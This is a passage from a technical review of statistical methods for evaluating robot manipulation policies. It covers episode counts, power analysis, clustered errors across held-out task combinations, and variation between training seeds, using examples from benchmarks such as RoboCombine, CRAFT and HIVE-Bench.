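In Wu and colleagues' results on ATOM-Bench, SmolVLA failed all 120 held-out episodes on the single-arm robot, so its average success rate on the held-out tasks is very probably below 2.5%. A score of 0 of 10 on one task is much weaker evidence. A policy with a true success rate of 15.8% on every task, the average that π0.5 achieved, would fail all ten episodes of a given task about 18% of the time. It would score zero on about two of the 12 tasks by chance alone, and it would be wrong to conclude that the policy couldn't do those two combinations.

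Differences between low scores are just as uncertain. LingBot-VLA and GR00T N1.6 each succeeded in 4 of 120 episodes on the same robot, and SmolVLA succeeded in none. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good policies would split four successes at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so the result doesn't establish that either LingBot-VLA or GR00T N1.6 is better than SmolVLA on these tasks. A policy would need at least six successes against SmolVLA's zero to bring that probability below the customary 5%.

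A run of failures can be strong evidence against a specific prediction. π0.5 failed to put both the fish and the garlic in the pan in all 50 episodes, so the upper limit on its success rate is 5.8%, far below the 56% expected from its success on each object separately. Fifty episodes were enough to reject that prediction, but too few to distinguish a success rate of 1% from one of 4%.

Low scores are also sensitive to faults in the test itself, which confidence intervals do not account for. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which five of 200 starting scenes register a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy has done anything meaningful. A policy that never moved would score 2.5%. The same five scenes produced false successes in every evaluation, so repeating the evaluation would not have helped. The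 researchers removed the five scenes and checked the video of every remaining success.

### Two results from held-out combinations

π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 120 held-out episodes on ATOM-Bench. The Wilson interval for its success rate runs from about 10% to 23%, and the Beta posterior with a uniform prior gives nearly the same range. The true rate could therefore be as low as one episode in ten or as high as almost one in four. Both are far below the 94% that the same policy reached on the demonstrated language tasks, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure.

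Yang and colleagues' real-robot test of CRAFT gives an even clearer result. On the held-out pairs, standard fine-tuning succeeded in 9 of 60 episodes (interval 8% to 26%) and CRAFT succeeded in 43 of 60 (interval 59% to 81%). The difference is 57 points, plus or minus about 15, and chance variation between episodes can't plausibly explain it.

However, the 60 episodes include only five for each pair. Suppose the CRAFT policy had the same success rate, 72%, on every pair. In a typical test, about two of the 12 pairs would still show five successes out of five, and about two would show two or fewer. A reader of the pair-by-pair results might conclude that the policy was better at some combinations than others, when the differences were due to chance. The test supports a claim about the average over these pairs, but hardly any claim about a single pair.

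### How many episodes it takes to tell two policies apart

Most papers claim that a new policy is better than an old one, which requires more episodes than estimating a single rate. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good policies. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of episodes needed for each policy is approximately

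n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For 60% against 70%, this gives 353 episodes per policy. A slightly more exact version gives 356, the figure in Gao and colleagues' survey. Because the difference is squared, small improvements take far more episodes to detect. Telling 60% from 65% would take nearly 1,500 episodes per policy, while telling 50% from 70% takes 93. A difference as large as CRAFT's would take about a dozen.

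If two policies have true success rates of 60% and 70%, a test with 20 episodes each would detect the difference only about one time in ten, and the worse policy would score higher about one time in five. Even 100 episodes each would detect the difference only about a third of the time. RoboLab recommends at least 100 episodes per task for differences smaller than ten points, but that is far too few for a comparison on a single task. As Abuelsamen (2026) explains in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, both rates are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either one, and two rates with margins of ±10 points can't resolve a gap of 10 points.

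Low power also exaggerates the improvements that tests detect. With 20 episodes per policy, a difference has to be about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true improvement is 10 points, every test that detects it will overstate it about threefold. A literature of significant results from small tests would therefore report larger gains than other laboratories could reproduce.

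An inconclusive test doesn't show that two policies are equally good. If each succeeds in 12 of 20 episodes, their true success rates could still differ by 25 percentage points in either direction.

### How many episodes papers report

Readers can make these calculations only if they know the number of episodes. Abuelsamen's survey covers 113 papers on learning to manipulate objects with multi-fingered robot hands, and only 70 of them state how many trials they used to calculate their success rates. Of the 89 papers with a real-robot experiment, 19 never give the number. The counts of papers that report a number are lower bounds, because the survey may have missed numbers reported in an unusual way. A second look at the papers raised the total from 55 to 70.

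The reported numbers of test episodes are small. Thirty-nine papers give a count for each task or condition, with a median of 15. The most common count is ten, in 16 papers. Another 24 papers give only a grand total, between 12 and 750, and seven give a number whose basis is unclear. Papers from 2025 onward state their counts slightly more often than earlier ones, but the counts haven't grown since 2024. Most of this work uses different hardware from the grippers discussed here, but the survey in *PhAIL* found similarly small samples.

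### When a small test is enough

The best argument for small tests is that real robots are slow. At one minute per episode, the 712 episodes needed to compare 60% with 70% would take almost 12 hours for one task, not counting repairs. ATOM-Bench required 2,700 episodes with ten per task. With 100 per task, it would have required 27,000, or 450 hours at the same pace. Abuelsamen cites one evaluation of a general-purpose policy that took more than 2,500 episodes and over 100 hours of human work at three institutions.

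A small test is a reasonable choice when the expected effect is large. Ten episodes are also enough to refute a strong claim. A policy with a true success rate of 90% would fail five or more of ten episodes in only about one test in 600. A laboratory can also learn in an afternoon whether a policy works at all on its robot. *NoTVLA* (2025) runs 100 simulated episodes per task but only 20 on the real robot, and it explicitly treats the real-robot results as a check that the policy can be deployed, not as the main evidence for broad generalisation.

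The argument for small samples fails when a paper uses the same 20 episodes to rank methods that differ by 5 or 10 points. The high cost of trials explains why the data are limited, but it doesn't make them more informative. The argument also fails when researchers check results as they come in and stop once the new policy is ahead, because ordinary confidence intervals assume the number of episodes was fixed in advance.

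Better tools can reduce the human labor and the number of episodes an evaluation needs. AutoEval, a system that resets the scene and scores episodes automatically, completed about 850 episodes of a drawer task in a day with three human interventions. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in tests designed to allow early stopping, scoring partial progress can separate policies sooner than counting successes.

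### When episodes are not independent

All these formulas assume that once p is known, one episode's outcome doesn't help predict another's. Real tests often violate this assumption because episodes may share a camera calibration, an operator, the lighting of one afternoon or a gripper that is slowly wearing out. The shirt-folding policy, for example, stopped working after the laboratory was reorganised. The earlier episodes all took place in one arrangement of the laboratory, so a confidence interval computed from them couldn't account for the change.

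When episodes come in groups with similar outcomes, the *effective* number of episodes is smaller than the actual one. For groups of m episodes with a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same group, it is approximately

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

When outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, fifty episodes in ten groups of five provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. In the extreme case, a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator repeats the same outcome every time it starts from the same initial state, so ten runs from that state give only one observation. Gao and colleagues recommend computing the uncertainty from whole tasks, runs or sites when these are the source of the correlation, and note that an episode of 1,000 time steps still counts as one trial.

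Whether the ordinary interval is too narrow depends on what the researchers want to claim. ATOM-Bench's 120 episodes come from 12 tasks that surely differ in difficulty. If π0.5 always succeeded on two of them and always failed on the other ten, repeating the test on the same 12 tasks would give the same score, so the interval from 10% to 23% would be too wide for a claim about those tasks. It would be much too narrow for a claim about new combinations in general, because the score would be based on 12 observations instead of 120.

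## Held-out combinations as a sample

The policy Motus succeeded in 75 of 380 episodes (19.7%) on RoboCombine's 19 ordered pairs of skills when the researchers gave it the correct plan and switching cue. This success rate is a much less certain estimate for new pairs of familiar skills in general than for these 19 pairs, because the researchers tested only 19 examples of a new pair.

### Finished grids and samples

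Some tests cover every held-out combination. The diagonal cube-and-plate benchmark holds out 12 pairs and tests all 12. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, use a larger simulated grid of 64 tasks, where a robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. They train policies on some of the tasks and test them on all the rest. Since no held-out combination in that grid is left untested, more episodes do make an estimate for the grid more precise.

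Other grids are so large that researchers can test only a sample of the combinations. The instructions in Qi and colleagues' benchmark combine six verbs, six colours, six objects, six sizes and five positions, which makes 6,480 combinations. Running 20 episodes of each would take 129,600 episodes. RoboCombine's 50 single skills could form 2,450 ordered pairs, although many would make no sense in one scene.

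If evaluators test a random share f of a finite grid, the error from testing only some combinations is multiplied by √(1 − f). Testing half the grid reduces this error by about 30%, while testing 19 of 2,450 pairs reduces it by less than 1%.

### The standard error for 19 combinations

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* lists Motus's success rate on every pair, with 20 episodes each:

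| Success rate | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 |
| 10% | 4 |
| 15% | 4 |
| 20% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 35% | 2 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 1 |

The binomial formula treats all 380 episodes as independent and gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 16% to 24%. To treat the pairs as the sample, we divide the standard deviation of the 19 success rates, 19.3 points, by √19 to get a *clustered standard error* of 4.4 points. With 19 observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.10 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from roughly 10% to 29%.

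The *design effect* is the factor by which grouping the episodes increases the variance of the average. Here it is (4.42 / 2.04)², or about 4.7. Dividing the 380 episodes by 4.7 gives an *effective sample size* of about 80. A design effect of 4.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.19 between episodes of the same pair. The correlation can be much higher. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model office assistants, measured 0.48 in a pilot. At that correlation, 20 episodes per task would give a design effect of about 10.

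For a claim about these 19 pairs alone, differences in difficulty between pairs don't count as error, and the standard error is only 1.8 points.

The interval from 10% to 29% also depends on the 19 pairs resembling a random sample of the pairs we care about. The benchmark's designers chose them, so the interval doesn't account for any tendency to choose easy or interesting ones. It also describes the average over many new pairs, and a single new pair could easily fall outside it. Ten of the 19 tested pairs did, and another four were at exactly 10%.

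### More episodes or more combinations

The variance of an average over K combinations, with m episodes each, has two parts:

variance = τ² / K + σ² / (K × m).

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true success rates across combinations, and σ² is the average variance of a single episode's outcome within a combination. More episodes shrink only the part with σ². For Motus, τ is about 17.5 points after subtracting the variation that 20 episodes per pair would produce by chance. If other pairs varied equally, different designs would give these standard errors:

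| Combinations | Episodes for each | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | 380 | 4.4 points |
| 19 | 100 | 1,900 | 4.1 points |
| 19 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.0 points |
| 76 | 5 | 380 | 2.7 points |
| 380 | 1 | 380 | 2.1 points |

Running five times as many episodes on the same 19 pairs would barely reduce the error, while spreading the original 380 episodes over 76 pairs would cut it by more than a third. But adding a pair takes more work than running another episode, because someone has to build the scene and write a success rule. Five episodes per pair are also too few to estimate the success rate on any one pair precisely.

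Wang and colleagues checked how extra episodes affected the measured success rate on a task in which the robot puts two objects into different containers. The average on held-out combinations was 15.0% with five episodes per combination, 15.7% with ten, 16.3% with 15 and 15.9% with 30. The average had nearly settled after five, which supports their choice of 30 episodes for measuring the grid they tested. These results don't show how the average would change with other objects and containers.

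The same reasoning applies to new objects. In the survey of robot hands, Abuelsamen writes that a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of episodes. Twenty objects with five episodes each give a margin of about ±20 points, and narrowing it to ±10 points takes about 93 objects. About 40 of the surveyed papers say how many unseen objects they tested. Half used ten or fewer, and only seven used at least 93. These requirements are deliberately cautious because they assume an average success rate near 50% and treat each object as a single success or failure. When success rates vary less from object to object, fewer objects are enough.

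### What an average can hide

A few easy combinations can account for most of an average. FastWAM, another policy tested on RoboCombine, succeeded in 23 of 380 episodes under the same conditions as Motus. Fifteen of those successes came from one pair, Living Room Tidy. FastWAM's average success rate is 6.1% with that pair and 2.2% without it.

The average also depends on the mix of task types. Fifteen of RoboCombine's pairs involve picking, placing and arranging objects, and Motus averages 22.7% on them. In the other four, the robot places something and then interacts with another object, and Motus averages 8.8%. Motus would have averaged 15.7% on a benchmark with equal numbers of both types. Before averaging, researchers should decide how common each type of combination is in their intended use.

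Two policies with nearly equal average success rates can also be good at different things. π0.5 trained with PRTI, which varies the starting states of single skills, succeeded in 69 of 380 episodes, and Motus succeeded in 75. But their success rates differ on 16 of the 19 pairs, and on ten of those by at least 15 percentage points.

| Pair | Motus | π0.5 with PRTI |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast Prep | 75% | 30% |
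| Checkout Counter | 30% | 0% |
| Living Room Tidy | 10% | 40% |
| Kitchen Switch | 0% | 20% |
| Average over all 19 | 19.7% | 18.2% |

With 20 episodes per pair, a gap of 15 points on one pair can easily be luck. But over all 19 pairs, the squared gaps add up to about two and a half times what chance alone would produce, so the policies seem to have different strengths. PRTI's success rate also varies less from pair to pair. The clustered interval for its average runs from about 13% to 23%, roughly half as wide as Motus's, although both policies had the same number of episodes.

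### Repeating the split

Results also vary with the choice of training combinations. Wang and colleagues trained policies on 55 different sets of tasks from their 64-task grid. Each set included every object, container and button at least once. They kept the total number of demonstrations the same when comparing sets of different sizes. In one comparison, success on held-out tasks was 0.8% after training on four tasks, 23.9% after eight and 82.3% after 16.

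Success on held-out tasks depended on which tasks were used for training as well as how many. Each task contains three pairs of parts: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Among training sets of the same size, held-out tasks generally had higher success rates when more of their pairs appeared in training. Two training sets of ten tasks therefore made different held-out tasks easy or hard, and a result from only one set would partly reflect which tasks the researchers happened to draw.

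The team also designed a set of 16 tasks in which every pair appears exactly once. A policy trained on this set succeeded in 78.2% of episodes on the other 48 tasks, about the same as the 78.6% for a policy trained on all 64 tasks and tested across the grid. The 64 tasks can be divided into four such sets. Training one policy on each set would hold out every task three times, which would help separate a task's difficulty from the effect of one split.

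The cube-and-plate benchmark could use a similar check. There are 24 ways to pair each of four cubes with its own plate, and the benchmark uses only the one where the colours match. A policy might learn "match the colours" more easily than an arbitrary pairing. If so, the other 23 splits could give higher scores.

Hussing and colleagues ran each of their CompoSuite experiments three times, changing the split, the initial weights and the sampling of data each time. With the uniform split, a modular network trained by behaviour cloning averaged 88% on held-out tasks, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With only one IIWA task in the training set, it averaged 11%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. The researchers considered three runs sufficient because each test covers many tasks. But in each run, all 63 held-out IIWA tasks depend on the same training set, so testing many of them doesn't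 average out an unlucky choice of the one IIWA training task. Because the weights and data sampling changed along with the split, the results don't show how much of the spread came from the split.

Which training method did better also depended on what the split restricted. When it restricted the IIWA arm, the modular network scored 18% with reinforcement learning and 11% with behaviour cloning, though this difference is within the spread of the runs. When it restricted the hollow box, behaviour cloning did better, at 25% against 14%, and the spread was much smaller.

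Language research has more systematic evidence. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, ranked six types of model on 18 splits from four datasets. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical and averages about 0 when they are unrelated. Agreement averaged 0.22 between different splits and 0.76 between different training seeds on the same split, so training randomness explains only part of the disagreement between splits.

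Even splits made by the same method can differ in difficulty. Keysers and colleagues built three splits of SCAN with compound divergences between 0.734 and 0.736, which suggests they should be about equally hard. Sun and colleagues found that T5, a pretrained language model, scored 24.6%, 34.1% and 11.1% on them. Its results on each split varied by at most about three points between training runs. A report based on any one of these splits would have misrepresented how well T5 handles new combinations.

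Repeated random splits show this kind of spread, but all of the splits can be too easy in the same way. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) found that random splits consistently overestimated performance on new data across several language tasks. *Splytters* (2026) describes the same problem in chemistry, where a random split puts close relatives of the test molecules in the training set. Chemists often hold out whole groups of molecules with the same core structure instead. For robots, researchers could restrict each arm in turn, then each obstacle, and report the results beside those from several random splits.

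### Analysing results by combination

When new training runs are too expensive, researchers can still calculate the uncertainty by treating each combination as one unit, for example with a *cluster bootstrap*. *ClawsBench* takes the success rate of each task, draws the same number of tasks at random with replacement, and averages their rates. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. With only 19 combinations, this interval tends to be slightly too narrow, by about a tenth in the Motus example.

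The choice of what to resample depends on the claim. LIBERO-Plus contains many variants of each original LIBERO task. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) resamples the variants in its main analysis, which addresses claims about other changes to the same tasks. An appendix resamples the original tasks to address claims about other tasks.

Grouping by task does not always widen an interval much. *ChunkTrust* (2026) tests a method that adjusts how many predicted actions a robot carries out before the policy predicts more. Over 50 simulated tasks, the method raised π0.5's success from 1,134 to 1,270 of 2,000 episodes, a gain of 6.8 points. Resampling whole tasks gave an interval from 3.75 to 9.95 points, almost the same as treating all episodes as independent. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so differences in difficulty largely cancelled out. The remaining variation was in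 the gain, which was negative on nine tasks.

Combinations can also share parts. If a policy can't recognise the green plate, all three held-out pairs with that plate may fail together, and 12 pairs then provide less information than 12 unrelated tasks. A *mixed-effects model* can represent this. For cube i and plate j, it might use

log(p_ij / (1 − p_ij)) = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where p_ij is the success probability, μ sets the overall level, a_i and b_j are the effects of the cube and the plate, and c_ij is the effect of that particular pair. The model treats these effects as random draws and estimates how much each kind varies. Large plate effects would suggest that the policy struggles with certain plates, while large pair effects would point to particular combinations. Four cubes and four plates are too few to estimate this variation well, so the model is more useful for larger grids.

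Such models also moderate extreme results when there are few episodes. A simple version without shared parts would lower Motus's estimated success on Breakfast Prep from 75% to about 65% and raise its four scores of 0% to about 3%.

All these analyses require results for each combination. RoboCombine's are public, so readers can calculate the clustered interval even though the paper reports only an average for each policy. For unseen objects, Abuelsamen recommends publishing the list of objects, the success rate on each and the number of episodes used to calculate it.

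## What a few training seeds can show

The success rates for Motus on RoboCombine describe one set of trained weights. Training Motus again on the same demonstrations with a different seed would produce a different policy, which might do better or worse on the same 19 pairs. Running more episodes with the first policy, or testing it on more pairs, would not show how well the second would do.

Whether variation between training seeds matters depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants to install a particular checkpoint on its robot can find out how well that checkpoint works by running enough episodes on enough task combinations. A paper that proposes a training method makes a claim about all the policies the method might produce. Each training run produces only one of those policies, so even ten thousand episodes with it give only one observation of the method.

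### What the ± on CRAFT's score measures

Yang and colleagues report that CRAFT scores 84.2% ± 0.3 on held-out pairs. They tested one π0.5 checkpoint three times, using the same 50 initial states for each of the 12 pairs every time. If the 600 episodes in a test were independent, the standard deviation of the score between tests would be √(0.842 × 0.158 / 600), or 1.5 percentage points, which is five times the reported 0.3.

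The shared pairs and initial states explain this close agreement better than luck does. If the starting arrangement largely determines whether the policy succeeds, the policy will succeed in mostly the same episodes each time, and the three scores will nearly agree. Three independent tests would agree this closely about 4% of the time, so luck could explain one such result. But the paper gives 18 scores on these pairs (six training methods on three models), and every ± is smaller than the standard deviation expected from independent episodes. With 600 new initial states, the score could still move by a point or more. *WorldToken*, which also repeats its tests on fixed episodes, states that its ± figures are "not uncertainty over independently sampled environments".

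Neither figure includes the effect of retraining, and the best evidence on that comes from the other two models. CRAFT raised the score on held-out pairs by 76 points for π0.5, 62 for π0 and 71 for GR00T N1.7. Each model required its own training runs, so the three gains are a rough substitute for repeated seeds. They are so large and similar that an unusually good run can't plausibly explain CRAFT's advantage.

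Another result from the same experiment is less certain. Low-rank adaptation raised π0.5's score from 8.4% to 46.3% but changed the scores of the other two models by less than two points, so the evidence for a large effect comes from comparing only two π0.5 checkpoints. Training π0.5 several more times with each recipe would show whether low-rank adaptation helps this model.

### The arithmetic of three runs

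Suppose researchers train R policies with different seeds, test each one, and obtain scores with an average of x̄ and a sample standard deviation of s. The usual 95% confidence interval for the method's true average is

x̄ ± t × s / √R.

The multiplier t is close to 1.96 when there are many runs, but it has to be larger when there are few, because s is only an estimate and is often too small. The table gives the multiplier, the resulting interval and the 95% range for the true standard deviation. All three assume that scores are normally distributed across runs.

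| Training runs | Multiplier t | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | x̄ ± 9.0 s | 0.45 s to 32 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | x̄ ± 2.5 s | 0.52 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | x̄ ± 1.2 s | 0.60 s to 2.9 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | x̄ ± 0.7 s | 0.69 s to 1.8 s |

With three runs, a "95%" interval of ±1.96 standard errors covers the true average only 81% of the time. An interval of ± one standard deviation covers it 77% of the time, and ± one standard error covers it 58% of the time. Going from three runs to five halves the width of a correctly computed 95% interval, far more than the usual gain from a larger sample, because the estimate of the standard deviation becomes much more reliable.

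*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn camera images into features a policy can use. For each encoder, the team trained the same kind of policy on 12 simulated kitchen tasks for a humanoid robot and tested it in 1,800 episodes. The main comparison uses one training seed, but the team also trained policies for four of the encoders with two more seeds.

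| Encoder | Seed 1 | Seed 42 | Seed 78 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 28.22% | 32.28% | 29.11% | 29.87% |
| VC-1 | 25.78% | 28.44% | 26.78% | 27.00% |
| RADIOv2.5 | 24.56% | 24.39% | 24.83% | 24.59% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 19.94% | 18.67% | 20.94% | 19.85% |

For DINOv2, the sample standard deviation is 2.13 points and the standard error is 1.23. Multiplying the standard error by 4.30 gives a margin of 5.3 points, so the interval runs from about 25% to 35%. The paper gives a standard deviation of 1.74 because it uses the population formula, which divides by three instead of two. With only three runs, this makes the standard deviation almost a fifth smaller.

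The ranking is more certain than the scores. All three seeds put the four encoders in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 576 times if the encoders were equally good. But the gaps between their scores depend heavily on the seed. The main comparison uses seed 42, which gave DINOv2 its best score and V-JEPA 2.1 its worst. DINOv2 leads by 13.6 points with that seed, compared with 8.3 and 8.2 with the other two.

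The standard deviations are also uncertain, because each comes from only three runs. DINOv2's was almost ten times as large as RADIOv2.5's, but a ratio this large between the largest and smallest of four such estimates isn't strong evidence that training with RADIOv2.5 is more repeatable.

### How much seeds matter in simulation

*WorldToken* has the largest set of repeated runs among these studies. It trained policies of five sizes on five amounts of data, with two seeds for each of the 25 settings. Two seeds give a very poor estimate of the variation between runs in any one setting, but the 25 pairs together give a fairly precise estimate of the average variation. The two success rates in a pair differed by 0.1 to 4.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs, averaged over all settings, was about 1.2 points. Only a small part of this variation is test noise, since each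 success rate is the average of three tests with 1,150 episodes each.

Results varied most between seeds when data were scarce. With 50 demonstrations per task, the standard deviation between runs was about 1.9 points, compared with 0.7 points at 2,900 demonstrations. Even with plenty of data, comparing two models on one run each can be misleading. At 1,000 demonstrations, the second-smallest model beat the smallest by 6.6 points with one seed and by 2.3 with the other.

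Results from several settings can partly make up for the lack of repeated seeds. The team also trained a version of its policy that keeps 50 units of information about each moment instead of one, with one run at each of five data sizes. It beat the standard version at every size, by 1.6 to 6.4 points, and also beat the standard version's second seed every time. A gain of 1.6 points from a single pair of runs would be weak evidence, because two runs of the same method often differ by that much, but the consistent gains across data sizes make the evidence stronger.

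### How much seeds matter on a real robot

Seeds can have a much larger effect than this. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, an inexpensive robot arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of their ten episodes. They started to move in 2, 3, 6 and 10 episodes, respectively.

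Together, the four policies succeeded in 15 of 40 episodes, with a Wilson interval of 24% to 53%. This interval treats the episodes as 40 independent observations. If we instead treat the four training runs as the observations, the standard deviation is 25 points, and the 95% interval for the method is about 0% to 77%.

The seeds differed mainly in whether the arm started moving. Once it did, the policies succeeded at similar rates. In most demonstrations, the arm stays still for the first few seconds because the operator hasn't begun to move. The study suggests that the training seed affects how strongly a SmolVLA policy learns to copy this pause. Diffusion Policy, a different type of policy, had the same problem and failed to start in 106 of 110 episodes. When trained on data without the pause, it failed to start in 15 of 150. Removing the pause was not tested with SmolVLA, but it might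 raise the success rate and make the seeds more alike.

The study also tested some checkpoints twice, which helps separate seed effects from ordinary test noise. The two tests of a checkpoint differed by an average of two successes out of ten. For ACT, a small policy trained from scratch, and for π0.5, the seeds differed no more than chance could explain, but ten episodes per policy can reveal only very large seed effects, so smaller ones may exist. With Diffusion Policy trained on 100 demonstrations, one seed had six successes out of ten, while a second had none in either of two tests. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed had seven successes in the first test to the first seed's three, but only two in a retest six days later.

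A follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compares two Diffusion Policy models that used a running average of their weights with two trained without averaging. The models with averaging started to move in 12 of 20 episodes, and those without it in 2 of 20. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.002, but it treats each episode as an independent observation, and a claim about averaging has only two training runs on each side to support it. The study therefore doesn't attribute the gap to averaging, which had no measurable effect on π0.5.

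### The warning from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from rewards for its own attempts, faced this problem earlier. Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) showed that variation between seeds and having few runs can distort conclusions. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) used power analysis to calculate how many seeds a comparison needs.

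In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that reliable comparisons may take too much computation to be practical. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and task, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each sample as a separate study, and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling. When every task had equal weight, the intervals missed the true values too often unless the study had about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Widely cited papers in the field often use one, three or five seeds.

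The figure of 100 seeds applies to intervals from a percentile bootstrap, which works like the cluster bootstrap but resamples training runs instead of tasks. The resampled averages can never fall outside the range of the observed results. For DINOv2's three runs, this method gives an interval from 28.2% to 32.3%, the lowest and highest scores, while the t formula gives 25% to 35%. If runs scatter symmetrically around the true average, all three land on the same side of it one time in four, so a "95%" bootstrap interval from three runs contains the true average only 75% of the time. The t formula avoids this problem when scores are roughly normal, but its intervals are often too wide to be useful.

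Seed effects are likely to be smaller in imitation learning than in reinforcement learning. In most reinforcement learning, the policy collects its own training data, so a lucky early discovery can change all the data it learns from later, whereas in behaviour cloning every seed trains on the same demonstrations. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.2 points, as in *WorldToken*, four runs of each method give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With DINOv2's standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same chance requires nine runs of each. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 24 runs of each method, even with the smaller standard deviation.

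These estimates may be too optimistic for held-out combinations. *WorldToken*, *HIVE-Bench* and the two studies of the low-cost arm all tested policies on tasks that appeared in training. Demonstrations constrain what a policy does on those tasks much more than on new combinations. In the diagonal cube-and-plate split, for example, "use the named plate" and "use the plate that matches the cube" fit the demonstrations equally well, and training randomness could affect which rule a policy learns. The evidence is mixed. Hussing and colleagues' scores on held-out tasks varied widely when only one training task used the IIWA arm, although their runs changed the split as well as the seed. In Sun and colleagues' language experiments, scores for the pretrained model T5 varied by only about three points between training runs on hard splits.

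### Dividing a budget among runs, combinations and episodes

The variance formula for combinations and episodes can be extended to training runs. Suppose researchers train R policies with the same method and test each of them on the same K combinations, with m episodes per combination. The variance of the overall average is

variance = β² / R + τ² / K + γ² / (R × K) + σ² / (R × K × m).

Here τ and σ² mean the same as in the formula without training runs. The new quantities are β, the standard deviation of the true average success rate across training runs, and γ, which measures how much the runs differ in which combinations they do well on.

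More episodes reduce only the last term. More combinations reduce every term except the first, and more runs reduce every term except the second. The term τ² / K drops out if the claim is limited to the tested combinations.

The Motus results give τ ≈ 17.5 points and σ ≈ 36 points. Suppose also that β is 3 points and γ is 8 points. A laboratory with time for 1,140 episodes could divide them in several ways:

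| Training runs | Combinations | Episodes for each, per run | Standard error for new combinations | Standard error for the tested combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 60 | 5.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 19 | 20 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 19 | 6 | 4.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 76 | 15 | 3.9 points | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 76 | 5 | 2.9 points | 2.1 points |

Increasing the number of combinations from 19 to 76 helps more than training nine extra policies when the claim is about new combinations in general, but additional training runs help more for claims about the tested combinations. Additional runs are also especially useful for comparing two training methods on the same combinations, because much of the difference in difficulty between combinations cancels out.

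The table shows the true error of each design, but researchers have to estimate that error from their data. A single run gives no estimate of β. With three runs, the multiplier of 4.30 makes the interval much wider than a reader might expect from the standard errors in the table. A laboratory should therefore prefer four or five runs to three when it can, even if each run then gets fewer episodes.

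Training costs money too. If one training run costs as much as c episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per run, for a claim about the tested combinations, is

√(c × σ² / (β² + γ² / K)).

With the values above and c = 300, this comes to about 177 episodes, or roughly nine for each of the 19 pairs. Suppose the total budget is equivalent to 2,000 episodes. The laboratory could train one policy and test it for 1,700 episodes, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points, or train four policies and test each for 200 episodes, which gives 2.2 points. If c is larger, the best design has fewer runs and more episodes per run, but the number per run grows only with the square root of c.

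### When retraining is expensive

Pretraining a large vision-language-action model several times costs too much, which is the main objection to repeated runs. But most of the methods discussed here change only the fine-tuning, which is far cheaper. Fine-tuning π0.5 for *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* took about ten and a half hours on one A100 GPU. Running 600 real-robot episodes at a minute each would take a person about as long.

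Researchers can already repeat fine-tuning on a fairly large scale. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, compared eight versions of π0.5 with different kinds of memory and trained each with three seeds. Their own version averaged 73.3%, and the best alternative averaged 66.8%. With three runs each, a lead of 6.5 points is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 2.9 points, so readers need the standard deviation as well as the averages.

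Even so, repeated training runs can be hard to complete. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* planned to train π0.5 with four seeds for each amount of data but finished only three models, from two seeds, because the computing platform stopped the other jobs early.

A laboratory that can't repeat every training run can repeat a few and use their variation to judge the rest. *HIVE-Bench* reports repeat runs for four of its 20 encoders, with an average standard deviation of about 1.4 points between runs. If the other 16 vary as much, two encoders with one run each must differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. In the main comparison, the top four are VGGT-Ω at 35.4%, C-RADIOv4 at 34.8%, DINOv2 at 32.3% and DINOv3 at 31.2%. Their order is uncertain because no two of them differ by 4.5 points. The difference between VGGT-Ω and CLIP, which scored 11.4%, is far too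 large for the choice of seed to explain.

Small models can also provide a rough estimate of seed variation, but an estimate from one model can be badly wrong for another. In the October results for the low-cost arm, SmolVLA's seeds differed greatly in whether the arm moved at all, while π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations, started moving in every episode.

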